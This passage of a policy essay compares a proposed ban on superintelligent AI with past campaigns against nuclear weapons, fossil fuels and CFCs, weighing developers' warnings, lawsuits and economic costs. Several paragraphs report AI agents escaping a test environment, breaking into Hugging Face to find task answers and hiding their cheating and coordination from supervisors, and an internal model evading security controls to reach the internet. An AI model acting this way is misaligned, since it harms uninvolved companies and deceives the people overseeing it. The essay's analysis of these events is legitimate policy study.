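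Pre-emptive bans also look more successful than they are if we count only the treaties that passed. Campaigners have sought a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, often citing the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, but more than a decade of diplomatic talks had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. Rosert and Sauer gave one reason in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, so diplomats found it harder to define what they were banning than they had with lasers built to blind. A ban on superintelligence faces the same problem, because superintelligence is a level of performance that a general-purpose system might reach.

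Drafters could also define the target by its maker's purpose, as the laser protocol does. Several AI companies have publicly said that they aim to build superintelligence, so a law against trying to build it could apply to them without anyone measuring a model. But a company could change its stated aim and continue the same research.

### Hiroshima, heatwaves and the attack on Hugging Face

Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have testified against nuclear weapons for decades. Setsuko Thurlow, who was thirteen when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, helped accept the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign behind the 2017 treaty. Nuclear weapons also harmed people in peacetime, as in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. One of its 23 crew members died that September, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against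 the bomb. Nobody had to infer the danger, because the petitioners wanted to ban a weapon that had already hurt people.

The harm from fossil fuels is just as real but harder to trace. A heatwave killed some 70,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2003. Stott, Stone and Allen calculated in *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (2004) that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Climate campaigners can therefore point to people who died and use a statistical argument to link their deaths to fossil fuels. Campaigners against superintelligence have no victims to point to and no such statistics. Sanders has had to draw on other disasters, such as Chernobyl and a global pandemic, to describe what AI might do.

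The nearest thing to visible harm in the argument for the Act is an incident in July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a task OpenAI had set them. According to Axios, they also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. Sanders cited the attack when he announced the bill.

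The incident shows that existing models can escape a test, attack a real company that had no part in the test, and conceal what they are doing, without any person wanting them to. A skeptic could call each of these steps speculation before 2026, but the argument about losing control no longer rests on thought experiments alone.

The episode does not show that the agents were superintelligent, that they wanted anything beyond finishing the task, or that more capable models would behave worse. More capable models might follow their instructions more faithfully, or they might hide their cheating so well that nobody noticed. The victim was a technology company, and a breach of its systems is unlikely to move the public the way a fisherman's death did.

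Movements do not necessarily grow when harm is most visible. The nuclear freeze campaign grew large 35 years after Hiroshima, when Americans had come to fear a new war, and the climate movement has not grown in step with temperatures, despite a string of record summers. Campaigners against AI may therefore be able to win support without a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about systems that already exist, so a voter alarmed by it has a better reason to support the Act's pause than its permanent ban on superintelligence.

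## What changes when the developers themselves warn of extinction?

Campaigners against superintelligence have no victims who can testify, but they can quote the people trying to build it. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement proposed no specific measures, so both supporters of a ban and executives who intended to keep training larger models could sign it. By late 2026, Altman and Amodei had made their own proposals, but neither had proposed a ban.

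### How the warnings became a plan to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier," but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) distinguished this request from a call for a slowdown in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but a CNN report, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), did not.

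Amodei's demands grew over the year. In June, he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must also improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

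The September essay set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

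On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
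- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Regulators would block models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic also acted on its own, putting off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

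In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His fifth principle could still delay a model indefinitely if safety research stalled. Amodei's plan would let companies keep working until a model reached a threshold, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make them stop work on advanced AI until a regulator had written rules.

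OpenAI took a similar position on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, took this to mean no limits at all. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most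 powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

A few employees go further than their employers and support the Act. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." So far, far fewer employees have publicly backed a ban than signed the July letter.

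### Exxon, the atomic scientists and DuPont

Exxon's scientists understood the danger of its product well, but the company cast doubt on it in public. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared every projection they could find from the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched the work of academic and government scientists. The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72 percent, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

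Exxon's scientists had expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science." Reporters did not uncover the internal research until 2015, so for decades climate campaigners had to argue with Exxon without being able to cite its own forecasts, which supported their case.

Other oil companies were more candid. In May 1997 John Browne, BP's chief executive, said in a speech at Stanford that the world could no longer discount the link between greenhouse gases and climate change. BP then set a target of cutting its operational emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, and reached it about eight years early. The target did not cover the oil and gas BP sold, which cause most of the emissions, and the company kept looking for more. AI executives are therefore not the first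 to acknowledge that their product is dangerous while continuing to make it, although none of the oil executives said that oil might end the human race.

Atomic scientists also warned that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. In June 1945 a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck at the University of Chicago's bomb laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and scholars warned in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to humanity. One signatory, Joseph Rotblat, had left the bomb project in 1944. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of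 the Cold War discussed arms control.

The closest nuclear parallel came in October 1949, when a government advisory committee recommended against an all-out effort to build the first hydrogen bomb. Its chair, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had just tested its own atomic bomb, and three months after the recommendation President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Like Altman and Amodei, the committee's members had unusual technical authority, but they had no company, shares or customers, so nobody could plausibly accuse them of promoting a product. Their opponents questioned their loyalty instead, and the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

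DuPont is the most hopeful precedent for regulating an industry with its consent. It was the largest maker of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and for a decade it resisted controls on them. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

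The science had become harder to dismiss after British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont also had business reasons. A lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the US government to regulate, and DuPont preferred a rule that would also bind its European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were unrestricted. A limit on CFCs would create a market for substitutes, which few companies had the skill to supply. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize this last motive in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), is more skeptical of the popular story that DuPont already had a substitute ready.

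AI companies share some of these motives. They too want rules that bind their competitors, which explains the second and third steps of Amodei's plan. But advanced models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither has a substitute for superintelligence that a ban would help it sell. DuPont's reasoning would lead an AI company to support common limits on how fast companies develop AI, but not a law against its main product.

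### The developers' authority

People tend to believe an admission that goes against the speaker's own interest. A legislator who has never used a frontier model may dismiss a protester's warning but will find it harder to dismiss the same warning from the chief executive who sells the model. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Campaigners against superintelligence can therefore skip much of the debate climate campaigners faced over whether the danger was real.

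AI campaigners have less of this advantage over the nuclear freeze campaign, because hardly anyone in 1982 doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. Reagan's administration opposed the freeze because it believed that the Soviet Union was ahead and that new missiles would deter an attack. Warnings about the bomb's destructive power did not address either belief.

Campaigners who quote Amodei on the danger of AI can expect opponents to quote his view that a pause is undesirable and infeasible. His warning deserves more weight. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), holding that an admission of guilt does not make the rest of a confession trustworthy, because people often mix the truth with self-serving statements. A developer's report that its models deceive their testers draws on direct knowledge and goes against its business interests,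 whereas its opinion that a pause is undesirable serves those interests. Whether a pause is feasible depends mostly on how China and rival companies would behave, which an AI executive has no special ability to predict. Amodei may still be right about a pause, but his authority on the danger is not evidence that he is.

The campaign against advanced AI also draws people from the industry. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one speaker was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Rotblat played a similar part in the movement against nuclear weapons, though he was not protesting against a public company.

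### Hype and rules that favor incumbents

Some people doubt that the warnings hurt the companies. Saying that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before and rumors were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much.

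A second suspicion is that the companies want rules their competitors cannot afford to follow. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and people who stand to profit can benefit from the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed the legal shops. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (*National Review*, 2026), Terry noted that Amodei wanted the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

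The charge fits parts of the plan better than others. The rules would apply only at the frontier, so they would not burden small companies building ordinary products. But they could make it harder for a new company to catch up, and a waiting period would tend to keep the leading companies in their current order. Amodei also wants to keep export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Parekh recounts that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Huang's was the loudest objection in the industry, and his company has its own interest because it sells the chips.

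A permanent ban on superintelligence is hard to explain as a plot by incumbents, because it would stop those same companies. (The Act's charters are easier to explain that way, since a large company could get one more easily than a small one.) But suspicion of hype still hurts the ban. According to Parekh, Washington called the September proposal a hoax. Someone who believes that companies invented the danger to sell their products has no reason to support a law against it, whoever proposes the law. Climate campaigners did not have this problem with Exxon, because nobody thought it was exaggerating global warming to sell more oil.

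### A milder demand from the industry

The companies' proposals also give politicians an alternative to supporting a ban. Amodei published his first essay nine days after Sanders announced the plan for a ban. On September 29, 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei wrote that the Accord supported industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

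The follow-up came in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These measures might catch a careless company, but a company that took precautions could still build superintelligence.

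The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress even before anyone signed the Accord, so we can't conclude that the Accord took the ban's place. What the Democrats do after they take control in January 2027 will be a better test. If they pass a law close to Amodei's five principles and then treat the matter as settled, the industry's proposal will have displaced the ban. But they might find it easier to strengthen a law that already lets the government block a training run than to write a ban from scratch.

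Both outcomes have precedents. DuPont's support for a limit in 1986 led to a treaty that governments soon tightened into a phase-out, helped by new evidence and by substitutes. ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax from 2009, but in 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed ExxonMobil lobbyist Keith McCoy saying that such a tax would not happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. One test of a proposal's sincerity is whether the company accepts any of the burden before the law requires it. Anthropic has accepted some. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and treats the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace in the race.

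Supporters of a ban or pause mostly thought the November essay did not go far enough. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened the September plan to braking from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when the driver needed to stop, and after the November essay he changed the 50 to 85. He also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to stop, whatever its competitors do.

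*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) was more welcoming. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support Amodei's first three principles and find the waiting period promising, though they want it to be longer. They would still pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race. A milder proposal can divide a campaign because some supporters will accept it, and these pause supporters would probably vote for Amodei's law if Congress offered nothing stronger.

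Anthropic's strategy rests on Amodei's argument that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by making safe practices attractive to recruits and customers, so that competitors copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company which leads in order to set an example also draws its competitors into a faster race to superintelligence, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic defends its approach as "a calculated bet," because powerful AI may be coming whether or not it takes part. That bet makes sense only if a ban is unlikely, so Anthropic has a reason to doubt that a ban can work, and its decision to keep building makes one harder to achieve.

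### Warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance's leader had wanted something milder than the Sanders bill. ABC News reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might someday destroy humanity.

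The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers. They also say that the threat from AI has forced them to divert money and staff from other work. They include this claim because a private plaintiff can use the law only after losing money or property. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court decided that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

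Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but they make an exception for the opposing party's own words. The nonprofits can therefore use an executive's warning against the company. The warning helps show that the company foresaw the danger and chose to continue, but it is much weaker evidence that the company is breaking the law now, since an estimated 1 in 4 chance of a bad future is an opinion about what might happen. A judge may also think Congress should decide whether to halt an entire industry.

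Lawsuits against oil companies use executives' words in nearly the opposite way. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019 for allegedly misleading consumers and investors about climate change, a claim that depends on the gap between what the company knew and what it said. AI companies that openly warn the public are harder to sue for deception because that gap is smaller, but they are easier to sue for recklessness.

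On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

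The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint must allege more than that competitors behaved alike. If the companies did agree, safety might not excuse them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for the National Society of Professional Engineers' rule against competitive bidding. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

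The antitrust suit gives campaigners an argument for legislation. Companies risk breaking the law if they agree privately to slow down, but not if an act of Congress requires them to, and courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them. Amodei concedes in his essay that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. But both suits give company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less in public. If executives take that advice, campaigners will lose the warnings that distinguish AI companies from oil companies.

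### Whose case do the warnings help?

The developers' warnings strengthen the argument for a ban more than they improve its chances of passing. They help most with people who would support strong measures if they believed the danger was real, since these people no longer have to choose between protesters and experts. They do little to persuade people who accept the danger but fear that China would continue alone. Truman had the same fear about the Soviet Union in 1950, and the warnings of the scientists who had built the first bomb did not change his mind. The warnings may even hurt the campaign among people who already distrust technology companies, by making the ban look like industry marketing.

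Developers' warnings of extinction probably help supporters of weaker rules more than campaigners for a ban. The chief executives who issue the warnings also endorse the weaker rules, and supporters can offer legislators a law that some of the regulated companies say they want. Campaigners for a ban have to accept the executives' testimony about the danger and reject their advice about what to do, which is reasonable but takes longer to explain.

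The warnings also come with promises that campaigners can use. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met. DuPont made a similar promise in a 1975 advertisement, saying it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. On March 4, 1988, it turned down three senators who asked it to keep that promise, because it did not consider the evidence sufficient. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would phase out production. It had taken thirteen years to decide that its condition had been met,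 and by then it expected to sell replacements for CFCs.

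## What would people give up under a ban, and when?

Consumers would lose no products under a ban on nuclear weapons, because only governments buy warheads. A sudden end to fossil fuels would stop most of the world's cars and furnaces. AI is much closer to fossil fuels than to nuclear weapons, since companies sell it, about half of American employees use it at work, and investors have put enormous sums into it. The benefits of oil and gas are just as immediate and commercial as AI's, and they are larger.

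### Deterrence, energy and help at work

Governments said they needed nuclear weapons to deter attack. The nuclear freeze would have left both superpowers' arsenals in place, so a voter could believe in deterrence and still support the freeze. Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" estimated that it would also save each superpower about $100 billion between 1981 and 1990.

The people who stood to lose from a ban on nuclear weapons mostly lived near weapons plants. In August 1981 Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, Texas, urged workers at the nearby Pantex plant, which assembled American warheads, to consider quitting. Hardly any quit, and the local United Way cut off funds to a Catholic charity that had offered to help those who left. Most American voters lacked Amarillo's ties to the industry.

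Nearly everyone uses fossil fuels, which supply about 80 percent of the world's energy. In November 2018, French drivers in yellow vests began blocking roads over a planned fuel tax increase of less than seven cents a liter, and the government dropped the increase within weeks.

AI is not yet as hard to do without. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026 in which 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. A separate tracker, described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), estimated that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all working hours in May and saved 2.2 percent, or a little under an hour in a forty-hour week when averaged over all workers. The people who would lose that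 time are often doing well already, because employees who use AI are more likely than others to have good jobs, according to *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026).

The AI companies' revenue is growing fast but is still small compared with the oil and gas industry's. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The two companies count sales through partners differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Together they come to about $130 billion,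 while the International Energy Agency puts the oil and gas industry's average revenue since 2018 at close to $3.5 trillion a year.

AI's effect on the wider economy has also been modest so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the surge in data center construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because roughly three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brought the gain to about 0.6 percent. Those estimates leave out any gains in productivity, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large." In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth had mostly begun before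 generative AI spread. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

If a law shut down every AI model tomorrow, Americans would be annoyed and some businesses would be in trouble, but people would still have electricity. Campaigners cannot count on the disruption staying this limited for long. In the tracker's surveys, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 40.7 to 45.2 percent in six months.

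### Benefits withdrawn and benefits forgone

Most proposals to ban advanced AI would leave today's models running. Some would take away benefits that people already have, while others would prevent benefits they might have had later. People usually resist the first kind of loss more. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would accept for it. The median answer was $7.12. Other students, who had no mug, chose between receiving one and receiving cash, and the median amount at which they preferred the cash was $3.12. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, but the first group saw the choice as giving something up. Later experimenters made the gap shrink or vanish by changing the procedure, so its size is uncertain, and results for mugs are a poor guide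 to how people value medicines. Politicians nevertheless behave as if the gap is real. Governments often refuse to license new oil fields but rarely ration gasoline in peacetime.

The AI proposals differ in the same way:

| Measure | Who loses | What they lose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence only | Patients and consumers | Cures and products that it might have made possible | After someone would have built it |
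| | Investors | Part of the value of their shares | When markets expect the ban to pass |
| Pause on all frontier models | Users and businesses | Better models, and current ones too if the pause covers sales | From the next release, or at once |
| | AI companies | The growth they need to pay for computing | Within a few years |
| Limit on data centers | Builders, chipmakers and host towns | Work, sales and tax revenue | At once |
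| | Users | Cheap and plentiful access | As demand outgrows capacity |

Voters would give up the least under a ban on superintelligence alone, because every product they use would remain on sale. They would lose more under a ban on new oil fields, because existing wells run down and the country would eventually produce less oil, while finished AI models do not run down. But this holds only if the ban covers nothing besides superintelligence, and the precursor clause of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might also take today's leading models off the market.

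People would give up more under a pause on all frontier models. Programmers and scientists, whose tools have improved every few months, would have to keep using the current ones. The cost to AI companies would depend on how long the pause lasted. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and some contracts require it to pay even for capacity it does not use. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which its present revenue could cover if it had few other costs. By EconoTimes' figures, about $381 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, or some $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would not cover that if it stayed at its October level. The company could sell existing models to more customers during a pause, but if nobody could offer a better model, rivals would probably compete on price.

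The costs of a limit on data centers fall on different people. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers but let existing ones keep running. Work could not "commence or proceed," so builders would have to abandon half-finished sites. The bill does not define "upgrading," and if the word covers replacing old chips with new ones, existing centers would slowly become outdated. The bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, so American chipmakers would lose much of their foreign market. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on product approval, job losses, the sharing of AI wealth, electricity bills and several other matters, and expressly lifted it, which could take many years.

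People living near data centers would at once be spared the noise and any rise in their electricity bills. Carollo and colleagues found that data centers had pushed up the price of memory chips and other supplies enough to raise headline inflation, so buyers of ordinary computers might pay less. Furman adds that extra demand from the boom raises interest rates, which holds back housing. These gains help explain why limiting data centers is politically easier than the economic cost suggests. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports that economists think the backlash threatens an important source of US investment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei regards hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, campaigners have found a target that its neighbors would lose little by stopping,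 but some of those neighbors may be content with lower electricity bills and have no interest in banning superintelligence.

### The cures that a ban might delay

The most serious loss under a ban would be medical. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If a ban delayed medical progress by that long, cures would again come too late for some patients. Their families' loss would be just as great, but they are unlikely to march against a ban because they would never know which discovery had come too late.

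Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, takes the argument further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could end most disease and aging, he argues, then building it would be like risky surgery for people who would otherwise die of their condition. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions, people alive now would do best if developers moved quickly to the brink of superintelligence and then paused briefly to make it safe. His calculation leaves out future generations, and someone who cares about them too would accept a longer delay to reduce the chance of extinction. The result also depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

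How much a delay in AI would harm patients depends on how drugs reach them. Amodei notes that a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and warns that without reform, AI-designed drugs would create a backlog. If candidates are already waiting for review, finding more of them a year later does little harm. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI methods once they work, such as toxicity predictions that would replace some animal tests and synthetic control groups that would let trials recruit fewer people. Governments could adopt many of these standards during a ban on superintelligence, and patients might gain more from faster approval than they lost from slower AI. But if regulators did clear the backlog, each year's delay in discovery would again delay treatment by a year.

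Campaigners also reply that AI need not be superintelligent, or even general, to help medicine. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers once spent months or years working out in the lab. Two of its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Training its second version took thousands of times less compute than the threshold for the Act's pause. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a model on about 2,300 molecules and used it to search a library of known compounds. It picked out halicin, a failed diabetes drug, which later killed several drug-resistant bacteria in mice and laboratory dishes.

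Narrow models have sped up particular steps of research, such as finding a protein's shape or a promising molecule. They do not decide which disease mechanism to study, design the trial or work out why it failed. Amodei's forecast relies on AI that could do all of those things. Narrower AI could therefore supply some of the cures, probably the ones where scientists already know what to look for. A ban's supporters should concede that others would come later under a ban.

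### What would play the part of solar power?

Once a substitute exists, campaigners no longer have to ask people to give up the benefits of what they want to ban. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Ending fossil fuels meant sacrifice to a voter in 1990, but by the time Just Stop Oil began its protests, much of it meant buying a different kind of electricity, although airlines and steelmakers still had no cheap alternative. Users of CFCs gave up even less. When the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, manufacturers switched to other propellants, which were often cheaper, and products such as deodorant still worked. Replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators cost more, but the Montreal Protocol created a market for them, as DuPont had expected.

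The nuclear freeze needed no substitute for nuclear weapons because both sides would have kept theirs, but abolition would need one. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than an army big enough to stop a Soviet invasion. Supporters of reducing that reliance, including the former defense secretary Robert McNamara, accepted that the alliance would need stronger conventional forces.

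For most everyday uses, people could rely on existing AI instead of superintelligence. Most firms have barely begun to use it, so they could become more productive for years without a better model. Specialized systems could do some of what superintelligence would do in medicine and engineering. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He argues that "tool AI" lacking at least one of the three could deliver most of what people want.

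Specialized AI gives campaigners an answer for voters, but it lacks two features that made solar power so useful to the climate movement. Solar power undercut coal on price, so some utilities switched without a ban. Specialized AI does not undercut general AI in the same way, because general models increasingly do the work of specialized software and customers like having one system for everything. Solar power also created companies that profit from restrictions on coal and lobby for them. The leading makers of specialized scientific AI, however, are often branches of the general AI companies. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google DeepMind and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, so it would gain little from a law that favored one over the other.

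Substitutes can also have their own dangers. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. A specialized model that designs proteins for medicine might help someone design a toxin, so a ban on superintelligence would not remove the need to regulate narrower systems.

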